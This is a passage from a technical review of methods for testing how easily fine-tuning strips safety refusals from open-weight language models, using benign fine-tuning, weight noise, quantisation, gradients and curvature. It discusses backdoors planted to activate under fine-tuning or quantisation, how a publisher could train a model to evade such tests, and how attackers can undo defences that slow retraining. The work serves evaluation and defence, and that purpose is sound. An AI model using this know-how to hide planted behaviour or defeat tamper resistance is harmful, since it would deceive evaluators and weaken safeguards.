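Most evaluators don't need a full search for a first look. They can instead fine-tune each checkpoint briefly on benign data and run the same harmful test prompts before and after. This takes less work and needs no harmful training data.

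A fine-tuning trial can be short because failures often come early. Ten updates on chat summaries did most of the damage to Llama-2's safety behaviour, and in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, training on 100 everyday instructions was enough to cause failure. Planted behaviours may take longer to appear, though the advertising planted by FAB had appeared by 2,000 steps of mathematics training and may have been detectable sooner.

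These examples suggest testing after perhaps 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps, then at widening intervals up to a few thousand if a planted behaviour is a concern. The FAB results also show why the evaluator should use more than one dataset.

*Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) has a good experimental design to follow. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with LoRA for one epoch on 2,000 school mathematics problems. They then tested it on 420 harmful prompts, and on 350 harmless ones to check whether it had begun to refuse too much. They repeated the experiment with five seeds, drawing a new sample of problems for each. Within a seed, every training method they compared used the same sample, which removes one source of chance differences between the methods. They used a separate language model to judge refusals because phrase matching undercounted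 them after fine-tuning.

By the earlier formula, five runs per checkpoint are usually enough to detect a gap of about 7 points if repeat runs vary as little as they did for the 1-billion-parameter Llama. If they vary as much as they did for Gemma-2-9B, the gap has to be about 30 points. Pairing the runs may make smaller gaps detectable.

Fine-tuning on benign data can reveal differences between models that fine-tuning on harmful data misses. In TamperBench, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 on StrongREJECT after benign attacks, while a version hardened with a method called CRL averaged 0.26. After malicious attacks, both averaged 0.85. A good result on benign data is therefore weak evidence that a model will withstand fine-tuning on harmful data. If the weights will be public, the evaluator should follow the benign trial with at least one harmful run.

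### What the test costs

A single fine-tuning run is cheap, but measuring fragility takes many runs. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that even when a model resists thousands of steps, an attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. TamperBench ran forty trials of each of eight fine-tuning attacks on 21 models, which adds up to 6,720 runs before its additional experiments. Comparing two checkpoints under one attack, with forty trials each, takes 80 runs, or $1,600 if each run costs $20. Comparing them under benign fine-tuning, with two datasets and five seeds, takes 20 runs, or $400. Larger models will cost more, and so will frequent testing during each run, since every check requires generating and judging hundreds of answers.

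These sums are small for a company that trains frontier models, but few developers report such tests. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model with published results from adversarial fine-tuning before release. Anyone comparing two released checkpoints will therefore usually have to run the tests themselves.

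## Testing with weight noise and quantisation

An evaluator can add random noise to a model's weights, or round them, and check whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so a model that keeps refusing after many random changes might also keep refusing after fine-tuning. The test requires no training, gradients or attack data, only the model's answers to harmful prompts.

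### Safety basins and VISAGE

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, added increasing amounts of noise to the weights of four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models refused harmful requests about as reliably as before until the noise reached a certain level, when refusals failed abruptly. The researchers call the region where refusals remain reliable a safety basin, because a plot of attack success rate (ASR) against noise has a flat bottom and steep sides.

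They summarise the basin in a score called VISAGE, where higher means safer. The procedure has five steps.

1. Draw a random number for every weight from a normal distribution. Together these numbers form a direction d in which to move the weights.
2. Rescale the direction in each layer i so that it is as long as the layer's own weights: d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ/‖dᵢ‖)·‖θᵢ‖, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares.
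3. Create disturbed models θ + αd̂, moving α from −0.5 to 0.5 in 20 steps. At α = 0.1, the noise in each layer is a tenth as long as the layer's weights.
4. Give each disturbed model the first 80 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, and calculate the ASR. Any answer without a stock refusal phrase counts as a success for the attacker.
5. Subtract each ASR from 100 to get a safety margin, average the margins, and then average the results for three random directions.

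Peng and colleagues chose three directions because the average had nearly settled by then in a trial with eight. One checkpoint therefore needs about 3 × 20 × 80 = 4,800 answers. The published formula is

VISAGE = E[S_max − S(α)], subject to S < S_max,

where S is the ASR, S_max is 100, and E is the average over values of α spread evenly across the range.

Peng and colleagues describe the score as an average over all the models they sampled, but the condition S < S_max, read literally, drops every point where the ASR is 100. Suppose one model has an ASR of 0 at 5 of 20 points and 100 at the other 15, while a second model has an ASR of 0 at 15 points and 100 at the other 5. The average margin over all the points is 25 for the first model and 75 for the second. Over only the points where the ASR is below 100, it is 100 for both, so the literal reading gives a narrow basin and a wide one the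 same perfect score.

It is also unstable. If the first model refused one of the 80 requests at each of its 15 broken points, the ASR there would be 98.75 and those points would count again. The model's score would fall from 100 to about 26, even though the model had become slightly safer.

The published results are some evidence that Peng and colleagues used the literal reading. They call VISAGE an average depth within the basin and leave measuring the basin's width to future work. Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 85.32, yet it complied with a harmful request in a sample answer at α = −0.25. If its refusals failed completely from there to −0.5, an average over all the points couldn't exceed 75. But one answer along one direction isn't enough to show that they did. An evaluator can avoid the problem by averaging over all the points and separately reporting how much noise it takes to reach a chosen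 ASR.

The scoring can also count broken text as harmful. Llama-2 stayed fluent up to about α = ±0.4, but at both ends of the range it produced strings of unrelated words, which a search for refusal phrases counts as successful attacks. Results in the outer fifth of the range may therefore mostly reflect general breakdown.

In other models, safety and general ability may fail at similar noise levels. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found that the safety basins of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B were about as wide as those for general ability. In a Mistral model, safety failed at much lower noise than general ability. An evaluator should therefore also test capability at each noise level, and use a judge that can recognise nonsense.

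### Four models ranked, two fine-tuned

Peng and colleagues ranked four models by VISAGE but reported fine-tuning results only for Llama 2 and Vicuna. The table gives ASR on all 520 AdvBench requests, and VISAGE scores under different system prompts (the standing instructions placed before a conversation). Llama 3 had no default system prompt, so its default score uses Llama 2's prompt.

| Model | ASR before | VISAGE, default prompt | VISAGE, no prompt | VISAGE, Llama 2 prompt | ASR after 10 harmful examples | ASR after 100 |
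|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.38% | 90.40 | 81.10 | 90.40 | not reported | not reported |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.19% | 85.32 | 80.68 | 85.32 | 85.2% | 95.4% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 1.15% | 82.04 | 64.90 | 73.69 | not reported | not reported |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 2.50% | 77.37 | 73.56 | 81.62 | 89.2% | 96.7% |

Peng and colleagues conclude that VISAGE measures the risk of fine-tuning, because Llama 2 has the higher score and stayed safer than Vicuna. This comparison is very little evidence, since a coin toss would order two models correctly half the time, and the ASR before fine-tuning gives the same order without adding noise to the weights. The final gaps between the models are also small, at 4.0 points after ten examples and 1.3 after a hundred. Repeat runs of a single model varied by more than that in the experiments on evaluation noise described earlier.

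Fine-tuning all four models would have helped only a little, because they differ in their pre-training, safety training and system prompts, any of which could affect both noise tolerance and fragility. A perfect result would have been encouraging, since a random ranking of four models is right one time in 24, but the weakened models that Jiang and colleagues built would provide a better test. Each has a parent that behaves almost identically but takes longer to retrain.

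The ranking also depends on the system prompt. Mistral is ahead of Vicuna when each has its own default prompt, but behind it when both have Llama 2's prompt or none. Vicuna's score with its default prompt is uncertain, since Peng and colleagues give it as 77.37 in one place and 73.26 in another. This unexplained 4.1-point difference is nearly as large as the gap between Mistral and Vicuna.

The VISAGE paper presents it as an advantage that the score makes no assumptions about the fine-tuning data. But in its experiments, Llama 2's final attack success rate was 95.4% after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, and only 0.2% when 100 safe examples were mixed in. A score that ignores the data can't predict which of these will happen. At best, it can help compare checkpoints that will be fine-tuned on the same data.

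When comparing two checkpoints with the same parent, the evaluator can reduce chance variation by adding identical noise to both and using the same system prompt. Comparisons between models of different sizes are less useful, because larger models tend to have wider basins. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) had no clear basin, and the 32-billion model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion model's.

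### What the size of a basin guarantees

Chen and colleagues also prove a limit on how much safety any fine-tuning can remove, based on the size of the basin. They add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. Let p be the share of harmful prompts that the noisy model handles safely, averaged over many draws of the noise. Let d be the distance that fine-tuning moves the weights, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. After fine-tuning, the same average is at least

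Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

The result follows from averaging over noise. The noisy versions of the original model form a cloud around its weights, and those of the fine-tuned model form a second cloud centred a distance d away. If d is small compared with σ, the clouds mostly overlap, so the two models' average scores can't differ much.

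For Qwen2.5-7B, the paper gives σ = 0.003 and p of at least 0.9. (One appendix gives σ as 0.03, but the reported distances match 0.003.) With these values, the formula guarantees that the noisy model will still handle at least 83% of harmful prompts safely after the weights move by 0.001, 61% after 0.003 and only 2% after 0.01, and real fine-tuning moves them much further.

| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | Distance |
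|---|---|
| Edge of the region that Chen and colleagues call guaranteed | 0.01 |
| Fine-tuning on harmful AdvBench data | 0.071 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, two runs | 0.25 and 3.14 |
| The developer's own further fine-tuned version | 152 |
| Typical length of the noise at σ = 0.003 | 251 |

Even the shortest of these runs moved seven times as far as the guarantee allows, and at that distance the formula guarantees essentially nothing. The bound also applies to the fine-tuned model with noise added, whereas a user would run the model without noise. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is loose and doesn't cover common fine-tuning.

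They point out that all the fine-tuning runs in the table moved the weights less than the noise did, and take this as support for their claim that benign fine-tuning inside the basin preserves a model's abilities. But the harmful run is also far inside the basin by this measure, and they don't report its ASR. When they moved the model along a direction obtained from harmful fine-tuning, safety collapsed quickly while mathematics, programming and general knowledge held up. When they moved it along the direction of the developer's own version, safety lasted about as well as under random noise.

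The distance the weights move therefore poorly predicts whether safety will survive. Peng and colleagues say that safety remains intact as long as fine-tuning stays within the basin. That can be true only if the basin's edge is measured along the path fine-tuning takes, and finding that path requires running the fine-tuning.

### How random noise can miss a trained weakness

The harmful fine-tuning run moved the model by only 0.071, but that is about 24 times as far as noise of length 251 typically moves it along the same direction. The noise is spread over about 7 billion weights, so along any one direction chosen in advance it typically moves the model by only 251/√(7 billion), or 0.003. To match the run along its own direction, the evaluator would have to raise σ from 0.003 to 0.071, but Qwen2.5-7B's programming score had already fallen to zero at 0.006.

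A weakness along one or a few directions can therefore stay hidden no matter how many random directions the evaluator tries. Gradient descent finds such directions easily because it follows the slope of the loss. Chen and colleagues also searched for the worst direction for each of three models, and every ability they tested collapsed at the smallest step they tried.

Directions taken from training data are more informative than random ones. Chen and colleagues compared directions from two sets of programming examples, one with deliberate security flaws and one without. Qwen2.5-7B lost its safety much sooner along the direction from the flawed code, while its general knowledge lasted about equally well along both. Finding these directions requires gradients, which makes the test less simple.

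Because VISAGE scales its noise by layer, it can also miss differences in how easily models can be retrained. In the earlier two-weight example, the models (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) gave the same outputs, but the second took far less retraining. If each weight counts as a layer, the scaled noise changes it by a fraction α of its own size, so both models' outputs become (1 ± α)(1 ± α) and their scores are identical. Unscaled noise separates the models because it changes the output by about σ·√(a² + b²), which is 1.4σ for the first and 10σ for the second. The same factor, a² + b², set the speed of retraining.

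Unscaled noise is therefore better for detecting this kind of difference. Scaled noise is useful for testing whether two models still differ once the scale of their weights no longer matters. An evaluator with enough resources should run both.

Random noise may be a better guide to what a model forgets during benign fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues pre-trained two versions of a 127-million-parameter GPT-2 model, one normally and one with fresh noise added to the weights at every step, then fine-tuned both on Alpaca. The noise-trained version forgot less. Its loss on general web text rose from 2.97 to 3.37, while the normal version's rose from 2.94 to 3.49. However, the model was very small and did not refuse requests to begin with, so the experiment could not test whether refusals survive fine-tuning.

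### Noise and rounding as triggers for planted behaviour

Disturbing the weights worked much better on the planted advertising in FAB, which fine-tuning is meant to switch on. Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether noise or quantisation could trigger it in Llama-3.2-1B without fine-tuning. The noise was normally distributed and scaled to the same total length in every layer. Quantisation saves memory by rounding each weight to one of a small number of values, 256 with 8 bits and 16 with 4 bits.

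They also tested two partial versions of the attack, one without the noise that FAB normally adds to the weights during the attacker's training and one without the simulated fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained the advertisement.

| Disturbance | Full FAB | Without noise in training | Without simulated fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (16 bits) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
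| 8-bit rounding | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 4-bit rounding | 91.8 | 55.5 | 0.9 |
| Noise of length 0.5 per layer | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Noise of length 1 | 11.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Noise of length 2 | 99.1 | 94.5 | 2.5 |
| Noise of length 3 | 97.7 | 95.6 | 19.4 |

Large enough noise clearly exposed the full attack. At length 2, the model advertised in 99.1% of answers, more than twice the rate after fine-tuning all the weights on PubMedQA. LoRA had activated the behaviour so weakly that an evaluator who tried only LoRA could have missed it. Testing with noise saves only a little time at this size, since fine-tuning the 1B model took about 20 minutes, but it would save more with larger models.

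The tests that missed the attack disturbed the weights too little. Rounding to 8 bits and noise of length 0.5 revealed nothing in any version. Noise of length 1 exposed the full attack in about one answer in nine but did not expose the version trained without noise. An evaluator should therefore try several levels of disturbance, including some strong enough to begin damaging the model.

FAB's training rewards the bad behaviour under noise, so noise would be expected to bring it out. But noise of length 2 also exposed the version trained without that reward. As with the probe-trained checkpoints, one possible explanation is that the normal behaviour is a slight correction that almost any large enough disturbance removes. If so, weight changes in many directions would expose this weakness, unlike one that only a particular kind of training can expose. Gloaguen and colleagues didn't test this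 explanation.

The version without simulated fine-tuning leads to a different kind of error. Noise of length 3 made the advertising appear in 19.4% of its answers, but actual fine-tuning left the rate at 0.2% or below. A positive result can therefore come from a planted behaviour that fine-tuning wouldn't activate. The evaluator would then be wrong about the trigger, though the publisher would still need to explain the behaviour.

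All these figures come from one planted behaviour in one small model, and Gloaguen and colleagues don't report results for a clean model under the same disturbances. This omission matters little for advertising, because a clean model wouldn't be expected to keep mentioning McDonald's. A clean comparison would be much more important for a planted jailbreak, since enough noise makes ordinary chat models stop refusing too. The evaluator would have to disturb the reference model in the same way and compare the changes in ASR, as in a fine-tuning test.

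### If the publisher expects the test

A publisher who expected a noise or rounding test could train the model to behave normally under both. Chen and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment suggests that noise tolerance, at least, is easy to train into a small model. FAB's noise term rewards abnormal behaviour under noise, so FAB's high detection rates may not carry over to an attack designed to avoid detection.

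Avoiding detection might make the attack weaker. A version of FAB trained without noise was harder to expose with mild noise, but fine-tuning it on PubMedQA activated the advertising in only 10.8% of answers, about a quarter of the full version's rate. Gloaguen and colleagues didn't train a version to stay hidden under noise, so it's unclear how much of the attack would survive that training.

An evaluator can make such preparation harder by keeping the noise levels and rounding formats secret and varying them between tests. This helps if the publisher trained against only a narrow range of disturbances, but not if the weakness appears only when the weights change in a particular direction. A checkpoint that passes therefore still needs a trial fine-tune.

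## Reading fragility from gradients, curvature and distance

Random noise can miss a weakness that lies along one particular direction in the space of weights. Gradients point along such directions, and an evaluator who has the weights can compute them without training the model. Each gradient requires a backward pass, which works back through the network from the loss.

### What to compute

The evaluator collects harmful prompts, each with a refusal and a compliant answer. The refusal loss is the model's average loss on the refusals, and the harmful loss is its average loss on the compliant answers. A third loss is the model's loss on data that a customer might train on. The gradients of these three losses are g_R, g_H and g_T.

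| Quantity | Formula | What it should predict |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the harmful gradient | ‖g_H‖ | The larger it is, the sooner harmful fine-tuning makes the model comply |
| Alignment of training with refusals | g_R · g_T / (‖g_R‖ ‖g_T‖) | If it is negative, training on the customer's data weakens refusals |
| Curvature | λ_max, the top eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix F | The larger it is, the more a small change to the weights can disturb refusals |

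The first two follow from the approximation introduced with the two-weight example, in which one small step on the customer's data changes the refusal loss by about −η g_R · g_T. For harmful fine-tuning, g_H replaces g_T. *GradShield* (2026), a method for screening fine-tuning data, scores training examples with a similar dot product, computed on the model before fine-tuning.

A model that already refuses reliably has a refusal loss close to its minimum, so g_R is close to zero, and the formula predicts almost no damage from any data. The damage then depends on the next term, which is the curvature. If the weights move by a small amount Δθ, the KL divergence between the old and new answers to harmful prompts is about

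½ Δθᵀ F Δθ.

To estimate F, the evaluator takes N harmful prompts, computes the gradient gᵢ of the log-probability of each refusal, and averages the products:

F = (1/N) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ.

The top eigenvalue λ_max of the Fisher matrix F is the largest value of vᵀFv over all unit vectors v. Moving the weights a small distance α along the v that gives this value produces a KL divergence of about ½λ_max α², the most that a move of that length can produce. Strictly, the Fisher matrix averages over the model's own answers, and researchers call the version that uses fixed refusals the empirical Fisher. For a model with 8 billion weights, F would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers work with one weight matrix at a time.

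### A harmless first step can still lead to damage

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain how ordinary training could damage refusals even if its first gradient doesn't affect them. Suppose, for example, that weight x affects the customer's task, weight y affects refusals, both start at 0, and the task loss is −x − c·x·y. The gradient at the start is (−1, 0), so the first step doesn't change y. But the gradient's second component is −c·x, whose size grows with x. After a short training time t, x is about t and y is about ct²/2. If moving y damages refusals by ½λy², the damage is about λc²t⁴/8, so training for twice as long does about sixteen times the damage.

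Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their result assumes that the refusal curvature is concentrated in a few directions, that the first gradient nearly avoids those directions, and that the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the training path towards them. Under these conditions, the damage early in training grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. They measure damage as KL divergence, so attack success rate (ASR) may follow quite a different curve. Their experiments also don't test the exponent. But the argument is a good reason not to trust a reassuring alignment score from a single checkpoint.

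The experiments do test an overlap score, ΔWᵀFΔW, where ΔW is the change in weights from fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets. When they updated all the weights, the score was clearly higher for openly harmful data and for subtler material, such as bad medical advice, than for benign data. The exception was a subset of Alpaca, which scored much like the benign sets even though it was selected because its gradients resembled those of harmful data. With LoRA, the score was not clearly related to how harmful the data was.

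Springer and colleagues present the score as a way to assess risk in advance. However, ΔW is only available after fine-tuning, when an evaluator could test directly whether the model still refuses. Using the first gradient instead of ΔW would avoid the fine-tuning but miss the bending that the theory is about.

### Curvature before and after benign fine-tuning

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (September 2026), in which 100 everyday examples undid a model's refusals, also measured curvature at each stage. The researchers further trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 10,000 refusals. They then computed the empirical Fisher for each weight matrix in each layer, using 100 harmful prompts with refusals and, for comparison, 100 science questions with correct answers.

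The refusal curvature was more concentrated. Its top eigenvalue made up 49% of the sum of the largest 64, compared with 27% for the science questions. The extra refusal training lowered the top eigenvalue about a hundredfold in most layers, which should have made refusals harder to disturb.

After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the curvature fell further in the middle layers but rose in the last ones. It rose 11.2-fold in the final layer's down-projection, the matrix that writes the feed-forward output back into the main activations. In a model trained on science questions instead of refusals, the corresponding rise for science questions was 1.2-fold. The researchers conclude that the model can still recognise harmful requests, but that fine-tuning disrupts the final stage that turns recognition into refusal.

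They support this by copying the final layer's activation from the refusing model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9% of the refusal's advantage over compliance at the first token. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model calculates its first-token probabilities directly from that activation, so copying it would restore nearly all of the advantage no matter where the damage had occurred.

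The study measures change in curvature as log₁₀(λ_max after / λ_max before). Calculating this requires the fine-tuned checkpoint, so it describes damage that has already happened. Only the λ_max measured before fine-tuning could predict the damage, and the ASR figures suggest it would do so poorly. The table gives ASR in per cent, averaged over two seeds.

| Llama-3.1-8B checkpoint | Before | All weights, 100 examples | All weights, 5,000 | LoRA, 100 | LoRA, 5,000 |
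|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| With 256 further refusals | 0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| With about 10,000 further refusals | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |

After full fine-tuning on 100 examples, the checkpoint with a hundredth of Instruct's curvature had an ASR 16 points lower than Instruct's. After 5,000 examples, the gap was under 4 points. After LoRA on 100 examples, the flatter checkpoint had the higher ASR. Each checkpoint's starting curvature was the same in every case, so a ranking based on it alone must be wrong for at least one of these kinds of training.

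Part of the explanation may be that low curvature mostly reflects confidence. Suppose a model refuses with probability p and otherwise complies, and training changes z, the refusal logit minus the compliance logit. The gradient of log p with respect to z is 1 − p. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts this gradient from 0.1 to 0.01, and the Fisher matrix contains the gradient's square, so the curvature falls by a factor of 100. The gradient of the harmful loss is p, which hardly changes. If z is equally sensitive to the weights in both cases, the time that harmful training needs to bring p down to one half is proportional to z + 1 − e⁻ᶻ. This gives 3.1 when z starts at 2.2 and 5.6 when it starts at 4.6, so retraining takes only 1.8 times as long despite the much lower curvature.

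A loss of confidence could also explain some of the later rise in curvature, but not the pattern across layers, because it would multiply every layer's curvature by the same factor.

The researchers also tested gradient alignment by fine-tuning Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients were least like those of harmful data. This gave an ASR of 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples, so alignment affected how bad the damage was, but most of it occurred even with the least aligned examples. When they chose examples a second way, the supposedly safer set did more damage than random examples to the checkpoint with 10,000 further refusals (an ASR of 70.6% against 63.4%).

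Gradients may also be more informative after the damage than before it. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) traces harmful behaviour back to training examples. When it used gradients from a Qwen model to link insecure code to later harmful answers, gradients taken after fine-tuning scored 0.604 and those taken before scored 0.552, where guessing would score 0.5.

### How the weights' spectrum governs training speed

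A developer could also change the curvature on purpose. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies how to make a released model slow to retrain. Its analysis uses the Hessian of the training loss (the matrix of its second derivatives), which has the same role here as the Fisher matrix had for refusals.

The central quantity is the smoothness constant L, a bound on how fast the gradient can change as the weights move. It is at least as large as the top curvature of the loss. Plain gradient descent makes reliable progress with steps of about 1/L, so a larger L calls for smaller steps and more of them. For a bowl-shaped loss, the best method that uses only gradients is sure to get within ε of the minimum after about

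√(2L‖θ₀ − θ*‖²/ε) − 1

steps, where θ₀ is the starting point and θ* the minimum. Making L four times as large roughly doubles that number. This is a worst-case guarantee, though, and an actual run may be much faster.

The researchers then relate curvature to the weights themselves. A singular value measures how much a matrix stretches inputs in one direction, and the whole set of them is the matrix's spectrum. Many blocks of the Hessian are products ABC in which B is a weight matrix. In that case

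top curvature ≥ σ(A) · σ₁(B) · σ(C) · cos φ₁ · cos φ₂,

where σ₁(B) is B's largest singular value, σ(A) and σ(C) are singular values of the other two matrices, and the cosines measure how well the stretched directions line up. Unless they line up very badly, increasing the largest singular value of a single weight matrix increases the curvature.

Their defence, SpecDef, multiplies the largest singular values in a few layers by a factor α and inserts a matrix beside each altered one to cancel the change. This is how (1, 1) becomes (10, 0.1) in the two-weight example. Even with α set to one billion, scores on four general benchmarks changed by at most one point. With a large enough α, every attempt to retrain Llama-3.1-8B on hazardous biology or harmful instructions diverged, meaning the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) doubled.

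Smaller values of α could make retraining faster. At the smallest step size tested, the unaltered Llama took 293 steps of harmful fine-tuning to reach a score of 60%. With α at 1,000, three runs took an average of 33 steps to either reach that score or diverge, and at least one diverged. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues expected this speed-up with adaptive optimisers, which adjust the size of each weight's step, because the altered weights produce larger gradients.

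The two-weight example behaves the same way under plain gradient descent. The top curvature of its loss is 3 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). A step size of 0.01 retrains the model at (10, 0.1) in one step, but any step size above about 0.02 overshoots and leaves the output further from 0 than it started. At (1000, 0.001), this limit is about 0.000002. Many language models stop learning at step sizes below about 0.000001, so once the limit falls below that, no usable step size remains. High curvature therefore makes a model easier to retrain up to a point and harder beyond it. If a suspect checkpoint has far higher curvature than its reference, an evaluator can't tell from that alone which is more fragile.

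### How far slow training can be relied on

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues also prove that an attacker can undo this kind of slowdown. They first show that, if the inputs are bounded and the parts of the network between the weight matrices don't amplify much, only the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit. They then show that an attacker can lower the curvature again by adding layers and spreading the stretching across them. If the largest singular value in n layers is M, adding (k − 1)·n layers can reduce it to M^(1/k). For M = 1,000,000 and k = 3, the largest singular value falls to 100.

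They tested this on a Llama model that had unlearned hazardous biology, with one layer altered and α at a million. Adding two layers brought relearning down to 100 steps, close to the unaltered model's 80. In a 360-million-parameter model with every layer altered, undoing the defence took 4 to 10 times as many parameters, depending on α. That might deter a casual user, but it would be a small obstacle for a well-funded attacker.

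An attacker may need even fewer resources. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could multiply each altered matrix by the one that cancels it, which restores the original layer without enlarging the model. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that attacks needing fewer resources than theirs are unlikely, unless the developer hides which matrices cancel each other.

An evaluator with the reference model should be able to spot such an alteration, because the altered model will have extra layers or unusually large singular values. The check is quick. Applying SpecDef to ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model took under 15 seconds, including the time to compute their singular values.

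The proof covers slowdowns caused by curvature. The researchers extend the conclusion to any method that lengthens harmful training, but this relies on earlier evidence that the alternatives, such as moving the weights further from a harmful solution, don't work well. A model could also train slowly because it has more to learn, and adding layers wouldn't supply the missing knowledge. But rescaling alone sped up the filtered Deep Ignorance model, so the scale of the weights may explain part of a slowdown attributed to missing knowledge.

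Developers still propose defences of this kind. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) repeatedly blends a model's weights with random ones to raise their condition number, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, so that relearning takes longer. If the delay comes only from the change in singular values, the same limits should apply.

### Curvature depends on scale, and so does training

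Under plain gradient descent, curvature can indicate how fast a model retrains. The models (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, but the second has over thirty times the curvature of the first and retrains faster at a step size of 0.01. The common objection that curvature depends on an arbitrary choice of scale therefore fails for plain gradient descent, because the choice of scale also affects retraining speed.

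It is stronger against a prediction that doesn't specify the optimiser. Most people fine-tune with Adam or AdamW, which divide each weight's gradient by an estimate of that gradient's recent size. So at first, every weight moves by about the step size, whether its gradient is large or small. With a step of 0.01 on each weight, the first model moves to (0.99, 0.99) and the second to (9.99, 0.09).

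| | (1, 1) | (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent: predicted fall, η(a² + b²) | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Plain gradient descent: output after one step | 0.98 | 0 |
| Adaptive optimiser: predicted fall, η(\|a\| + \|b\|) | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Adaptive optimiser: output after one step | 0.98 | 0.90 |

The second model is still more fragile, but its output falls five times as far as the first model's instead of fifty times. If the steps stayed at 0.01, the first model's output would halve after 30 steps and the second's after 5, compared with 50 and 1 under plain gradient descent.

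If the optimiser turns the training gradient g_T into the update −η·u(g_T), the refusal loss changes by about −η g_R · u(g_T). *GradShield* includes a function like u in its formula. For LoRA, the gradients should cover only the added matrices. An evaluator can calculate this predicted change for several optimisers. If the suspect model looks more fragile than the reference under all of them, the scale of the weights is a less likely explanation.

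Step size matters in real models too. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues retrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that had unlearned hazardous biology. At the smallest step size, a version made with a method called ELM regained the knowledge in 120 steps, while one made with RMU hadn't fully recovered after 510. At the largest step size, they took 20 and 23 steps. A gradient measurement might therefore predict the difference at the smallest step size well but poorly predict what an attacker who tunes the step size could do.

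### Distance travelled during retraining

Weight distance, the length of the total change in the weights, is simpler than any of these measures. Some defences limit how far fine-tuning can move a model's weights, on the assumption that a model close to a safe one is also safe.

Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, tested that assumption by fine-tuning a model on harmful examples while tightly restricting how far its weights could move. Between steps 60 and 600, the share of harmful answers rose from 8% to 73%, while the distance fell from 0.90 to 0.88. Learning a benign task without the restriction moved the weights by more than 2. Harmful runs also moved the weights less than benign ones in the earlier tests on Qwen2.5-7B, so a small distance does not indicate that a model is still safe.

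A repeat of the test used representation drift, the distance between the two models' internal activations. Between steps 120 and 480, drift stayed near 35 while the share of harmful answers rose from 12% to 59%. Benign training again produced more drift.

These experiments show that safety can collapse even when training is constrained to move the model only a small distance. They don't show that distance is uninformative in ordinary fine-tuning, which has no such constraint, but the larger movement under benign training suggests that distance would be misleading there too.

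Lu and colleagues also tested whether harmful training depends on a few special directions. They used the smallest possible LoRA adapter, froze half of it at random values and trained only the other half. Harmful training succeeded in every trial, and they conclude that harmful directions are everywhere. That may be an overstatement, because the trainable half has one number for each output of a layer, usually thousands, so the optimiser still had many directions to combine. The result is compatible with the claim that refusals are sensitive in only a few directions, since even a random set that large will partly overlap with them. But it does mean that a small gradient along one known harmful direction is weak evidence that a model's safety behaviour will resist retraining.

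Where the drift occurs seems to matter more than its total size. While training on a mixture of harmful and ordinary data, the researchers held the activations for a few harmful prompts close to their original values, one layer at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, 76.8% of answers were harmful after training with layer 2 held, 55.9% with layer 30, and 5.8% with layer 32, the last layer. The final activations determine the next token, so holding them in place is close to holding the answers in place. For the same reason, comparing the current final activations of two checkpoints adds little to comparing their output probabilities and won't reveal a hidden difference in fragility.

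### Distance from the reference model

Without retraining anything, an evaluator can measure only the distance between the suspect model and its reference. Some researchers have argued that after unlearning, a greater distance from the original model makes the removed knowledge harder to recover.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, tested this on 30 unlearned checkpoints based on Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They compared each checkpoint's distance with the amount of knowledge that returned after relearning. The rank correlation was −0.36, where −1 would mean the checkpoints that had moved furthest always recovered least. It was −0.56 for the smaller model and −0.17 for the larger one. Without the checkpoints made by the researchers' own unlearning method, the overall correlation was −0.10.

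They propose a score called FRAG, which considers which weights changed. In a linear layer, the gradient for a weight is proportional to the activation of the input it multiplies. If an input is active on the forgotten material but not on the data used for relearning, training can't change the weights attached to it, so a change made there should last. For each weight W with input activations x_f on the forget set and x_r on the retained data,

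forget importance = |W| · x_f / (x_r + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Retain importance swaps x_f and x_r. FRAG is the cosine similarity between the squared weight changes and forget importance, minus the same similarity for retain importance. It requires both models and some data, but no backward passes.

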